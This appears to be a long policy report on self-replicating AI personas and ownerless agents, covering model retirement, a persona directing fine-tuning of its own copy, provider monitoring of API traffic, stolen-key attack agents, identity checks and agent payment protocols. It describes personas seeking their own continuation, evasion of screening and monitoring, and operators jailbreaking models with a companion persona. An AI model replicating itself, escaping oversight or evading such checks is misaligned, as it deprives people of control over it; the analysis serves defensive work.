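After OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it moved existing ChatGPT conversations to newer models, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Someone who reopened a chat with a persona would see the whole history but get replies from a different model.

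Anyone with an API account could use a form of GPT-4o for about eleven months after it left ChatGPT. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI would remove chatgpt-4o-latest, the API model meant to match ChatGPT's, in mid-February 2026. In *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user asked the company to keep it, and another replied that three dated versions of GPT-4o were still available. In November 2026, OpenAI still accepted requests to the August and November 2024 versions but planned to shut them down on 14 January 2027.

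Those versions are older than the persona wave, so they may not behave like the model people remember. Kirgis and colleagues found large differences even between ChatGPT and the API model OpenAI offered as its equivalent.

### What users lost

More than 20,000 people signed petitions against GPT-4o's retirement. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and he called its removal "evil". Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said that her persona, Jayce, made her feel understood, and she feared that the shutdown could lead to suicides. The Decoder reports both accounts, along with about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion that a victims' group has collected, most involving GPT-4o. The model clearly helped some people and harmed others, but a provider can't count either group from evidence like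 this.

Some users stay attached to a chatbot that has harmed them. A participant in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* concluded that the chatbot might have lied but refused to abandon it, because a true friend wouldn't leave "after one fight". Users like this may need support when a developer retires the model, and they may be among the most determined to rebuild the persona elsewhere.

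ChatGPT users had 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's retirement, while organisations could keep the model in their custom GPTs for another seven weeks. A longer notice period would be kinder, but it would also give people more time to save spores and try them on other models. A provider could at least tell users plainly that the new model will answer differently, let them export their conversations, and direct those who are struggling to human help.

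A developer can retire a model without deleting it. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Users still lose access to their companion, but the developer can reverse the decision, and researchers can repeat tests on the old model. The developer has to keep the stored weights secure because it couldn't control a stolen copy.

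### Whether these steps ended the persona wave

According to the paper on the persona self-replication experiment, OpenAI suppressed the wave of awakened personas by first training its models against them, then rerouting suspicious conversations, and finally switching off GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

The timing is consistent with OpenAI's steps having reduced new persona cases, but OpenAI gave other reasons for them. Its documents on training and routing concern distress, delusion and emotional reliance, and its retirement notice concerns usage and better replacements. The steps also overlapped with press coverage, lawsuits and perhaps fading novelty. Separating these causes would require regular counts of new persona cases around each date, and results from the same seeds on each version of the model.

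The researchers think that suppression depended on three conditions:

- **OpenAI had full control of the hardware and weights.** A developer that publishes a model's weights gives this up. OpenAI itself released two open-weight models in August 2025.
- **OpenAI was willing to train against the personas.** The return of GPT-4o that same month shows how quickly customers can change a company's mind.
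- **Other developers didn't offer the personas a refuge.** A company could do so without intending to. In the test by Moore and colleagues, a version of Grok 4.20 gave delusional replies about 70 per cent of the time, against 16 per cent for GPT-5.4.

### A persona that specified its own training data

The same researchers tested what a persona could do with access to fine-tuning, a service that lets customers train a model further on their own examples. They trained the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on 224 conversations to create a parent model that supported an awakened persona from Reddit.

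The persona then directed the training of a copy:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained fine-tuning to the persona and asked what a successor should preserve.
2. Sonnet turned the answers into a specification with 7 types of user, 10 topics, 10 essential behaviours, 16 vocabulary terms and 8 things to avoid.
3. Sonnet wrote the users' messages for 50 new conversations, and the parent model wrote the persona's replies.
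4. The researchers fine-tuned ordinary GPT-4o on those 50 conversations alone.

They measured the result with the seven-description test, without giving the models the persona's prompt:

| Model | Preference for the awakened persona |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4o | −1.08 |
| Parent, trained on 224 conversations | +0.88 |
| Copy, trained on the persona's 50 conversations | +1.38 |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | +0.25 |
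| Llama-3.3-70B, trained on the same 50 conversations | +0.42 |

Training clearly changed GPT-4o's answers, but the copy scored higher than its parent, when a faithful copy should score about the same. Training had a weak effect on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers had reused GPT-4o's replies instead of generating new ones with Llama, which made the transfer harder.

In the recognition test described earlier, the persona gave 29 correct answers out of 50 (58 per cent). Guessing would produce a result at least this far from half about a third of the time (p = 0.32). But 50 pairs are too few to establish that the persona and its copy are indistinguishable, since the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44 to 71 per cent.

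When the persona acted as judge, it also mistook ordinary GPT-4o's prompted answers for its own in 39 of 50 pairs, which casts more doubt on the test. The researchers had rewritten the judge's instructions once because the first version favoured exaggerated imitations, and they think another revision could reverse this result too.

Training had barely changed Llama's preference score, yet when the prompt was used, the judge could not tell the trained Llama from the parent, scoring 52 per cent. This is further evidence that much of the resemblance comes from the prompt. If so, a user who has saved a good prompt may not need fine-tuning, and the main advantage of fine-tuning would be that the persona appears without a prompt.

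The experiment covered one persona, with 50 probes and a model as judge. It shows that a persona can usefully specify training data, but not that it could obtain the means to train a model on that data. The researchers supplied the accounts, the training tools and Sonnet's help. The persona had no money and could not start a training job without the researchers.

### Screening fine-tuning jobs

Fine-tuning can undo a provider's retraining. It can also put a persona in the model's weights, in which case the conversation contains no seed text for a filter to detect. A fine-tuning job of 50 conversations is too small for its size to attract notice. Providers that sell fine-tuning therefore have good reason to screen the jobs customers submit.

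Testing the finished model before the customer can use it would be better than checking the training data for words like "recursion". The provider could run the seven-description test on the model before and after training, then hold long conversations with it to see whether it urges users to spread the persona. A word check would be a weak screen because the persona in the experiment advised against decorative talk of recursion and against prompts that openly ask the model to perform its identity.

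A developer shouldn't refuse a job just because the preference score changes a lot, since companies legitimately train characters for games and companion apps. The developer has much stronger grounds to refuse if the model repeatedly generates requests for strangers to copy it. These tests add cost and delay to every job, and a customer could evade them by training a character that behaves well until a particular phrase appears.

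OpenAI is ending fine-tuning for most customers anyway. It stopped new customers from creating fine-tuning jobs in May 2026 and will stop existing customers on 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI shuts down their base models, which it will do on 14 January for the GPT-4o versions. In its notice, OpenAI doesn't present this as a measure against personas. Companies that fine-tune open-weight models for customers can run the same checks, but nobody can impose them on someone who has the hardware to fine-tune a model themselves.

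Retiring a standard model is mostly an inconvenience to an agent that covers its own expenses, because the agent or its owner can switch to another model and keep the same identity files, wallet and customers. An agent that relies on a fine-tuned model loses more, because it can't copy the weights from OpenAI's servers. But if it has saved the training conversations, it can pay another company to train a replacement.

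## Monitoring API traffic for agents without an accountable owner

An agent that pays for its own inference needs an account with a model provider or a reseller, and every request it makes passes through that account. Even if it switches models, its payment details, identity files and hours of activity usually stay the same. A provider can use these records to look for agents without an accountable owner, meaning an identified person or organisation that answers for the agent and can stop it.

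An agent without an accountable owner may be hard to notice. As *Personality Self-Replicators* points out, an agent that does no visible harm looks like any other web application that calls a language model, and it uses little computing power.

### What a provider can see

A program identifies itself to the provider with an API key, a secret string that it sends with every request. Anyone with the key can use the model, and the provider bills the key's account.

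| Signal | What a provider can learn from it | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and accounts | How many programs draw on one account, and since when | One key can serve hundreds of agents |
| Billing | Who pays, and which accounts share a card | Resellers and virtual cards separate the payer from the user |
| Network addresses | Which server or country the requests come from | Many customers share a host, and proxies hide the origin |
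| Timing | Whether requests follow a clock or a working day | Companies also schedule jobs by the clock |
| Repeated openings | Which accounts load the same identity files | Popular templates repeat too |
| Tool calls | What the agent is trying to do | Engineers rent servers and copy files as well |
| Content | The agent's aims, and what it writes about its owner | The provider may have promised not to keep it |

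Repeated text at the start of requests is probably the most useful signal, because the framework sends the identity files repeatedly. Researchers at the security company Sysdig were able to reconstruct how an attacker's whole tool worked because it sent its full instructions with every request. Providers that give discounts for repeated input already have to recognise it. An agent can change its payment card, server and account name and still send the same opening text, although it can also reword its files.

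Tool calls can reveal when an agent copies itself, because the model writes commands as requests for the framework to run. When BobClaw copied itself overnight, its provider could have seen the commands that set up the new server. Minutes later, requests with the same opening would have arrived from a new address. A provider can estimate the reproduction number on its own service by counting such sequences.

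### From grouping accounts to suspending them

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company deals with misuse: it detects suspicious activity, investigates, works out who is responsible where the evidence allows, and bans the accounts. With an ownerless agent, there may be nobody to identify. A provider could therefore add a step in which the registered owner has to show control of the agent:

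1. Group accounts that send nearly the same identity files or share payment details. Matching addresses or activity times can strengthen a link but shouldn't create one, because thousands of unrelated customers rent servers from the same hosts.
2. Find the groups that grow, especially where a new account appears soon after an existing one issued commands to rent a server.
3. Look for long activity with no human turn, meaning no message that a person wrote. A framework can send its automatic wake-up prompt in the same form as a typed message, so the provider has to infer the difference from fixed intervals and unchanging wording.
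4. Ask the registered owner to confirm control.
5. Limit the accounts while waiting for an answer, suspend them if none comes, and report them to hosts and other providers if there is evidence of theft or uncontrolled copying.

To confirm that an owner controls an agent, the provider could ask them to stop it for ten minutes at a time the provider chooses, and then check that the requests stop. Emailing the owner a link to click is a poor test, because an agent that reads its owner's email can click it. An agent could also pause itself, so the provider needs identity checks as evidence that a person is behind the account. Owners who can't safely pause an agent at short notice, for example because it monitors hospital equipment, could register a contact person in advance.

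While the provider waits, it can hold spending at its current level and refuse to issue new keys. This lets a legitimate business keep running while making it hard for an ownerless group to grow. But the limit may alert the agent, which could use the time to move its money to another provider. If a group is already multiplying and covering its costs, the provider should suspend it immediately and correct any mistakes afterwards.

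### Two hundred support agents or two hundred copies

Suppose a provider finds two sets of 200 agents, and the agents within each set share an opening. One set belongs to a company that answers customers' questions, while the other consists of copies of a single agent.

| | The support company | The copies |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | One account, three years old, with 200 keys | 200 accounts, all less than a month old |
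| Payment | One monthly invoice | 200 virtual cards |
| Repeated opening | The company's support policy | The same identity files, with small edits |
| Growth | From 180 agents to 200 in a year | From 5 to 200 in four weeks |
| Human turns | Thousands of customer messages a day | None; requests arrive every 30 minutes |
| Tool calls | Look up an order, issue a refund | Rent a server, copy files, check a wallet |
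| Request to pause one agent | An administrator does so within the hour | No answer, or 200 similar answers |

A program that looked only for repeated text would flag both sets, so growth rate is a better way to tell them apart. The number of copies grows about 2.5-fold each week, so a provider that waited a week for an answer without blocking new accounts would find about 500 of them.

The provider will still contact many innocent customers. Suppose it has 10,000 groups of this size and 10 have no owner. It keeps only the groups whose accounts are less than a month old, which leaves 9 of the ownerless groups and 2 per cent of the others, or about 200. It then keeps only those that have gone three weeks without a human turn. If nine in ten of the remaining ownerless groups and one in ten of the others meet that condition, about 8 ownerless groups and 20 ordinary ones are left. If the provider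 banned all 28, more than two thirds of the bans would be mistakes, but asking 20 companies to pause one agent would disrupt them little.

If Alice deliberately runs 200 copies of BobClaw on her own account, they have an owner and the provider has no reason to suspend them, though it should make sure she knows how much they cost.

### What providers have disclosed about account networks

Much of the public evidence on grouping accounts comes from efforts to stop unauthorised distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the output of another developer's model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The figures are Anthropic's own and concern its competitors.

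That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. An OpenClaw agent that wakes every 30 minutes and makes one request each time would reach that number in two weeks, so a per-account volume limit low enough to catch much of this activity would also have caught ordinary agents. Anthropic found the activity by comparing accounts. In DeepSeek's case, it saw identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts. It also used network addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

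Anthropic says these developers bought access through proxy services, which spread requests over many accounts and replaced each account Anthropic banned. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

The pattern continued after February. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), operators affiliated with Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual cards and connections routed through people's homes. When Anthropic banned the pool, the traffic quickly moved to a second one. The company now tries to link such accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. It can also require suspicious users to verify their identity, and it bans those who don't.

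These networks show that people can keep thousands of accounts open despite bans, which is discouraging for providers hoping to exclude a determined agent. But companies with staff and money paid for these networks. The traffic was also unusually repetitive, because the companies wanted large amounts of training data. An agent that only needed to keep operating could send fewer and more varied requests.

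The September report also describes a China-based studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. The personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions looked like ordinary companion role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money from it, so Anthropic couldn't have relied on classifiers that read one conversation at a time.

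OpenAI's reports describe similar enforcement. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) summarises cases from February in which OpenAI banned accounts for romance scams, fake legal services and influence operations, some of which used the API. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such actors rarely use only one platform and may use different models at different stages of their work. When they do, no single provider sees the whole operation.

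Published bans are a weak measure of success. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 after finding them through automated safeguards and human investigation. The number of similar accounts it missed is unknown.

### Subscriptions used in agent frameworks

Some agents ran on chatbot subscriptions instead of metered API keys. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use the allowance in their Claude plans for OpenClaw and other third-party frameworks, and asked them to pay for that use separately. The company said it hadn't designed the plans for how these tools use its models, and that it had to manage limited capacity.

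Anthropic's stated reasons were cost and capacity, but such a rule also makes it harder for an agent to support itself. In the earlier example, a flat plan at $200 a month that covered all the inference would have brought the agent's total costs to about $230 a month instead of $930. Metered billing makes an agent pay for what it uses and gives the provider a separate key to monitor and cap. The rule also raises costs for hobbyists whose agents harm nobody, and some of these hobbyists will choose a cheaper model from another company.

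### Stolen keys

If an agent uses a stolen key, the account has a real owner who doesn't know about the agent. That owner may also run legitimate agents on the account, so asking them to confirm control would help only if the question described the unfamiliar activity.

In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec ran a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. An attack agent connected to it and sent its full instructions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, Symantec published its findings on 21 October. The agent's instructions were to find AI services that anyone could reach, use them to plan break-ins, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency-mining software. The agent had about 74 tools and permission to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

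The operators also tried to stop commercial models from refusing. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026), they presented reading secret keys as ordinary programming work and cast the model as a fictional companion for whom refusal would be a betrayal. They wrote this persona for their own purposes, and it did not need to persuade a user.

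People built this agent, chose its aims and directed it. Symantec thought its tools for finding more keys suggested a design that could sustain itself, "with each compromise capable of funding the next". But the honeypot never ran those tools, and TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec's report gives no number of victims. The capture is much stronger evidence of what the operators wanted the agent to do than that it succeeded.

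Amazon has since reported a more advanced case. CJ Moses wrote on the company's security blog that its decoys received requests between 3 October and 5 November 2026 from agents running on ARTEX, an open-source framework for security testing. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* explains that the agents stole keys from exposed AI applications, checked that they worked and added them to a shared pool, which they used to pay for the inference needed to find more. Amazon called this a "self-sustaining operation", but Amazon's account relied largely on the agents' own records, and people were still telling the agents which countries to search and in what order.

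Stolen keys matter because they let an agent run with little or no income. With a stolen key, the daily costs of the agent in the earlier example fall from $31 to $1 for its server, or to nothing if it runs on a hijacked machine. It doesn't have to find customers or compete with human workers.

A single stolen API key could fund hundreds of agents. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, described an attacker who found one of its agent systems, asked an agent for its key and used the key for three weeks. The attacker used credits worth about $600,000, which the model's developer had given METR for free. That is about $28,600 a day, enough inference for about 950 agents like the one in the example. METR overlooked the attacker's usage partly because its own tests use so many tokens and often produce spurious errors about usage limits.

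### Controls on stolen keys

The owner of a key can restrict it to certain models or network addresses, among other limits. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* mentions a Cloudflare investigation into a stolen token that had no address restrictions or rate limits. Attackers used it to request about 400 database copies in an hour. Address restrictions don't help if the attacker works from inside the victim's systems. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes an attacker who ran agents in a victim's own cloud account, so the requests came from legitimate addresses.

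A spending cap works wherever the requests come from. With a cap of $100 a day, three weeks of theft would have cost $2,100. An organisation that runs large tests can't put such a low cap on everything, but it can give each project its own key and limit. A cap doesn't stop a thief who uses a little of each key's limit across many keys. In the September report, Anthropic describes a hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys and rotated between them to blend in with their owners' traffic.

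Rapid revocation makes stolen keys less valuable. An agent that always needs a working key has to find about 17 a year if each one works for three weeks, but at least 365 if owners or providers cancel stolen keys within a day. But replacing every key at once can stop a company's own work. The security company JetStream describes one such case, which reduced productivity and disrupted production systems. It recommends giving each user and agent a separate key so that the company can cancel one without affecting the rest.

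Providers can also compare each key's current traffic with its past traffic. If a key has been used for a year with a retailer's support template and is suddenly used to send instructions for scanning the internet, the provider should suspend the key and call the owner, even if total spending has barely changed.

### Traffic that providers can't attribute

A reseller's customers all look like one customer to the provider unless the reseller identifies them. Developers can also have less information about end users when they sell access to their models through cloud companies. A provider could require resellers to give each customer a stable ID and answer questions about suspicious customers. This would reduce customers' privacy somewhat. Honest resellers might still agree, but the proxy services described above exist to avoid such questions.

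Unofficial resellers can also make it much easier for an agent to break even. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) reports on one that advertised open-weight and commercial models for around ten cents per million tokens. At that price, the example agent's 5.5 million tokens would cost 55 cents a day instead of $30. Such offers may be dishonest. Anthropic found a seller of cheap Claude access that secretly supplied a different model and stole its customers' login details.

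Under a zero-retention contract, the provider agrees not to store what a customer sends or receives, often because the material is confidential. The provider can still check each request as it arrives and keep billing records, but it can't go back and compare last month's openings. Anthropic says some state-linked researchers abused zero-retention access, and concludes that providers need some stored data to detect misuse, at least for dangerous biology. For agents, a provider could ask to keep only hashes of the openings for a short time.

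Grouping accounts by payment method and network address raises privacy concerns because it can link family members who share a card or dissidents who use the same proxy. The provider should use billing and timing records first and let staff read content only when a group meets several conditions.

Legitimate agents may run unattended for months, for example to check a website for faults. *Personality Self-Replicators* says it may become very hard to tell acceptable agents from unacceptable ones, and notes that agents may disguise their requests or divide a task into harmless-looking parts. Owners would tolerate being asked once a year to confirm that they control their agents, but if asked every week they would automate their answers, and the provider would learn nothing.

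Even perfect monitoring covers only the provider's own service. In a November 2026 alert, the FBI found that ARTEX attackers mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, because they were capable, cheap and rarely refused requests (The Vanguard USA, *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*). Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) cites a count of 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program for hosting open-weight models. About half could carry out actions as well as write text. If an agent uses one of these servers, a model provider has no account to suspend.

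### What suspension costs the agent

Monitoring should work well at stage 2, where an agent copies itself through its owner's accounts, because the owner can answer questions and the agent has no money of its own to take to another provider. Alice would learn about BobClaw's second copy from a spending alert within a day or so, and she could delete it. If she has lost interest or died, the provider can treat her silence as a sign that no one is overseeing the agent and close the account before her card expires.

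At stage 3, where an agent covers its own costs, suspension cuts off one supplier and may push the agent to the half-price model considered earlier, which would bring its spending to $16 a day. Suppose it earned $35 a day before the ban. If it now finishes half as many jobs, it earns $17.50 and can keep running. If it finishes only a third as many, it earns under $12 and loses money every day, so it will stop when its savings run out unless it finds better work or steals a key.

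## Checking who pays and who is responsible for an agent

A suspended agent can start again under another name if opening an account takes only an email address and a card number. Identity checks make this harder because a person has to show an identity document and often their face. But a model provider's check covers only the sale of inference. An agent also pays for servers, data and domain names, and other companies decide what checks to make on those payments.

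Most checks also establish only part of what makes an owner accountable. A passport check may identify someone who doesn't know what the agent is doing, and a bank can block a card without knowing that an agent uses it.

### Identity checks on model accounts

Anthropic asks only some users for identification. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, the request may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. The user needs a government photo ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs, as well as student and employee cards. The process usually takes less than five minutes.

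OpenAI has several checks. A customer has to confirm a phone number before creating a first API key but not for later keys, according to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* For some products, models and programmes, the company may also verify the customer's business, identity or both, as OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* explains:

- For a business, OpenAI wants the legal name, the address and accurate information about what the organisation does or plans to do with its models. It may also ask for a registration number and for proof that the person applying is authorised to do so. It may compare the answers with official registers.
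- For an individual, it wants a physical government ID and, in some cases, a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation.

Singh (2025) reported that in 2025 an ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, so one willing person could have verified about four a year. The present rule is much stricter, but customers who fail or skip the check keep the access they already have. An agent that can do its work with the models open to everyone may therefore never need to pass the check.

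Passing an identity check shows that a person whose face matched a real document was in front of a camera at one moment. In AISI's 2025 tests, every model failed a simple version of this check that accepted uploaded pictures. A live camera is harder to fool, and it is easier for an agent, or someone running one, to find a human who will take the selfie.

### Borrowed names and absent owners

Suppose someone passes the check and rents out the account for $100 a month, or about $3.30 a day. The agent in the earlier example would then need about $34.30 a day to break even, up from $31. An agent that earns $35 a day could still afford the rent.

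Replacing a banned account is harder, because under OpenAI's rule the agent needs a new person each time. If each account in the Alibaba-linked pool described earlier had required a person's face and passport, its operators would have needed nearly 5,000 willing people. Identity checks therefore hinder large networks of accounts more than a single agent with one helper.

They also don't limit how many agents run on one account, since a verified customer can create hundreds of keys. A spending cap does limit the number. If the provider allows each verified individual $100 a day, one account can run three agents at $31 a day each, and a fourth copy would need another verified person.

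An owner can also lose interest. Suppose Alice verifies her account in January, leaves BobClaw running and has forgotten about it by June. The provider's records still show a real person with a valid card. A new selfie would show that she still responds, but not that she can stop the agent. The provider should therefore combine it with the test described earlier, in which the owner has to pause the agent at a time the provider chooses. It could ask for both when the account's spending doubles, so that most customers wouldn't need regular checks.

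### The privacy objection

An identity check links a legal name and a face to an account that may contain very private conversations. Persona Identities, an outside company, collects and holds the documents for Anthropic, which can look at them when needed, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train models on them and to disclose them only where the law requires it. Persona may use them to verify people and to improve its fraud prevention. A post in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *[Help] “Organization could not be verified”*, says Persona runs OpenAI's checks too. If so, a breach at Persona could expose customers of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and they couldn't change their faces the way they could change a stolen password.

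The checks also exclude some honest people. The user who started that thread had tried a passport, a driving licence and a national ID without success. OpenAI's staff can't override a result. Anthropic can still ban a person who passes verification, for reasons that include being under 18 and having signed up from an unsupported country.

These drawbacks are a good reason not to check everyone. Someone asking a chatbot about an illness poses no risk of being an ownerless agent, but an account that spends $500 a day on requests with no human turn may be run by one. A provider that asks for ID only when an account spends above a certain amount, or when monitoring finds a suspicious group of accounts, collects far fewer IDs and still covers most of the agents it is looking for.

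### How an agent pays through x402

An agent with money can pay many sellers without opening an account. The most widely used protocol for this is x402, which Coinbase and Cloudflare developed and the Linux Foundation now oversees. It uses stablecoins, cryptocurrency tokens whose value follows that of an ordinary currency. Nearly all x402 payments are in USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by Circle.

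If BobClaw wants to buy a page of market data for one cent, the payment works as follows, according to Cloudflare's *x402*:

1. BobClaw requests the page from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with the web's long-unused status code 402, "Payment Required", and gives the price, the token, the payment network and the address to pay.
3. BobClaw's wallet software signs a transfer of one cent to that address, and BobClaw repeats the request with the signed transfer attached.
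4. The server checks the signature and submits the transfer to a blockchain, a shared public ledger. It usually leaves this step to another company, called a facilitator.
5. The server sends the page and a confirmation of payment.

In one version of the protocol, the agent signs for a maximum amount and the seller charges according to use, which suits inference.

BobClaw needs a wallet for this, but no account, password or API key. The facilitator pays the blockchain's transaction fee, so BobClaw doesn't have to hold a second currency. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that the payment looks like any other transfer of the same technical type on the ledger. Nothing in it identifies a person or marks the payer as an agent.

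A wallet's owner can limit an agent's spending if the owner set up the wallet and kept control of it. Lightning Labs' *The Agents Are Here and They Want to Transact* (2026) describes a similar system for bitcoin in which an agent can spend only its allotted budget. An agent that holds the only key to its wallet has no such limit.

Several companies can still stop an x402 payment. The seller can refuse it, and a facilitator can decline to submit it, though there are at least 30 facilitators on the blockchain Base alone and a seller can do without one. Circle can also freeze the tokens. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that both Circle and Tether, which issues another dollar stablecoin, freeze tokens when sanctions require it. A self-custodied wallet therefore protects an agent less than it seems to, because Circle can freeze the USDC in it even though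 no company can freeze the wallet itself. An agent can avoid this by holding bitcoin, which has no issuer, but it is then exposed to changes in bitcoin's price.

### How much agents spend this way

The total number of x402 payments is a poor measure of how much agents use the system. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, counted 198.9 million payments worth about $52.7 million on three blockchains since May 2025. Hodge writes for TRM Labs, which sells blockchain analysis. After removing payments that addresses made to themselves, bulk transfers from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, Hodge was left with $25.6 million. Between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of that appeared to come from agents.

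*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by another method. The researchers examined 136.7 million payments on Base over 280 days and traced which wallets had funded the payers and where the sellers then sent the money. In 21 per cent of cases, a wallet had paid itself or the money had gone round a closed loop. Another 64 per cent stayed within a group of linked wallets, which could be deliberate inflation or a company's internal bookkeeping. Only 15 per cent went to a recipient outside any group the researchers could identify. They estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost only about $356,000 in fees, which the facilitators cover.

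Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports 109.6 million payments totaling $15.0 million up to 21 April 2026, excluding test payments and payments made to inflate volume. The average payment was about 14 cents.

According to Hodge, agents move only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402. If they spent all of it on inference and hosting, at the earlier example's rate of about $930 a month each, that would keep between five and twelve agents running. The estimate may be too low, because Hodge assumes that a real agent pays varying prices and so excludes an agent that buys one service repeatedly. Even the permissive estimate of 7.5 per cent, spread over about 16 months, would keep only about 130 agents running.

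Selling through x402 doesn't look like a reliable source of income either. Ling and colleagues matched the main catalogue of x402 services against the ledger and found 811 distinct recipients on Base. Of these, 624 had received any payment. Half of those 624 had earned less than $4 in total, and the example agent would spend $4 in about three hours.

These figures suggest that x402 is not yet supporting many independent agents, though they don't rule out a few. Such payments are hard to monitor because, as Hodge points out, each one is too small to trigger a bank-style alert for large sums, and there are too many for alerts based on frequency.

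### Signed permission and card payments

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, starts from the assumption that an agent spends someone else's money. It adds a signed record of what that person allowed, which AP2 calls a mandate. Google announced it in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, PayPal and Coinbase, according to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*. The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, covers purchases that the user approves individually and purchases that an agent makes while the user is away. If Alice wants BobClaw to rent a server overnight, the second kind works like this:

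1. BobClaw drafts a permission, for example to rent one server for at most $20 before morning.
2. Alice reads it on a screen controlled by ordinary software, with no language model involved, and signs it. The permission includes BobClaw's public key, which lets others verify BobClaw's signatures.
3. BobClaw chooses a server, and the hosting company sends a signed description of the order.
4. BobClaw signs the final order and payment with its private key and attaches Alice's permission.
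5. The company that holds Alice's payment details checks that the payment fits the permission before it releases them. The hosting company checks the order in the same way.
6. The hosting company's payment processor takes the money, and BobClaw receives signed receipts.

If Alice later disputes the charge, the mandates and receipts show what she approved and what BobClaw bought, so AP2 provides better evidence of responsibility than a payment alone. But it proves only that the holder of some credential gave permission. The company that issued the payment details may or may not have checked that person's passport. The specification also lets sellers rely on a list of trusted agent companies instead of the user's signature, and lets one company fill several roles, so a careless company could approve its own agents.

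The current version of AP2 doesn't cover how one agent might pass a permission to another, so a copy of BobClaw should need a new signature from Alice. But if the files BobClaw copies include its private key, the copy can sign as the original until the permission expires. AP2 recommends the shortest workable expiry time, and the company that holds the payment details should also accept each permission only once.

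Card payments identify the cardholder through the issuing bank. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Visa Intelligent Commerce extend existing authorisation and fraud controls to purchases that an agent starts. Mastercard has backed AP2. An agent with a cardholder's permission can then buy things much as the cardholder would. The bank can refuse a payment, and the cardholder can dispute it.

Visa acknowledges that it is unsettled who is responsible when a malicious prompt redirects an agent's spending. It could be the person who gave the agent the task, the platform that ran it, the company that built the model or the seller. Visa also acknowledges that the rules for disputes are designed for cases with one clear order to examine, which doesn't fit chains of agents that pay each other thousands of times an hour.

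| Way of paying | Who is identified | Who can set a limit | Who can stop a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402 with USDC | Nobody, only a wallet address | Whoever controls the wallet | The seller, the facilitator or Circle |
| Bitcoin from a self-custodied wallet | Nobody | Whoever controls the wallet | The seller, by refusing it |
| AP2 | The person who signed, if the company holding the payment details has checked | That person, in the permission | The company holding the payment details, the payment network or the seller |
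| Card schemes for agents | The cardholder | The cardholder and the bank | The bank, the card network or the seller; the cardholder can dispute it later |

The main commercial argument for stablecoins, that fixed card fees make one-cent payments impractical, is much weaker for inference. An agent that spends $30 a day can top up a prepaid balance by card once a week, so fees keep few businesses from using a provider that takes only cards. Such a provider does exclude people who can't get a card.

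### Rules and registries

Financial rules mostly apply to companies that handle other people's money. Allen and colleagues cite 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the US agency that combats money laundering, which counts exchangers and administrators of virtual currency as money transmitters, but not ordinary users. Someone who pays for a server from their own wallet is a user, while an exchange that converts their coins into dollars has to identify its customers. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, similarly places duties on companies that exchange, transfer or hold cryptocurrency for customers. A payment between two self-custodied wallets may therefore involve nobody who has to identify either party.

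These rules assume that a person controls each wallet. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) notes that the regulators who wrote them did not anticipate software that makes payments with no human involved. If an agent has no owner, the rules give little guidance on who is responsible for its wallet.

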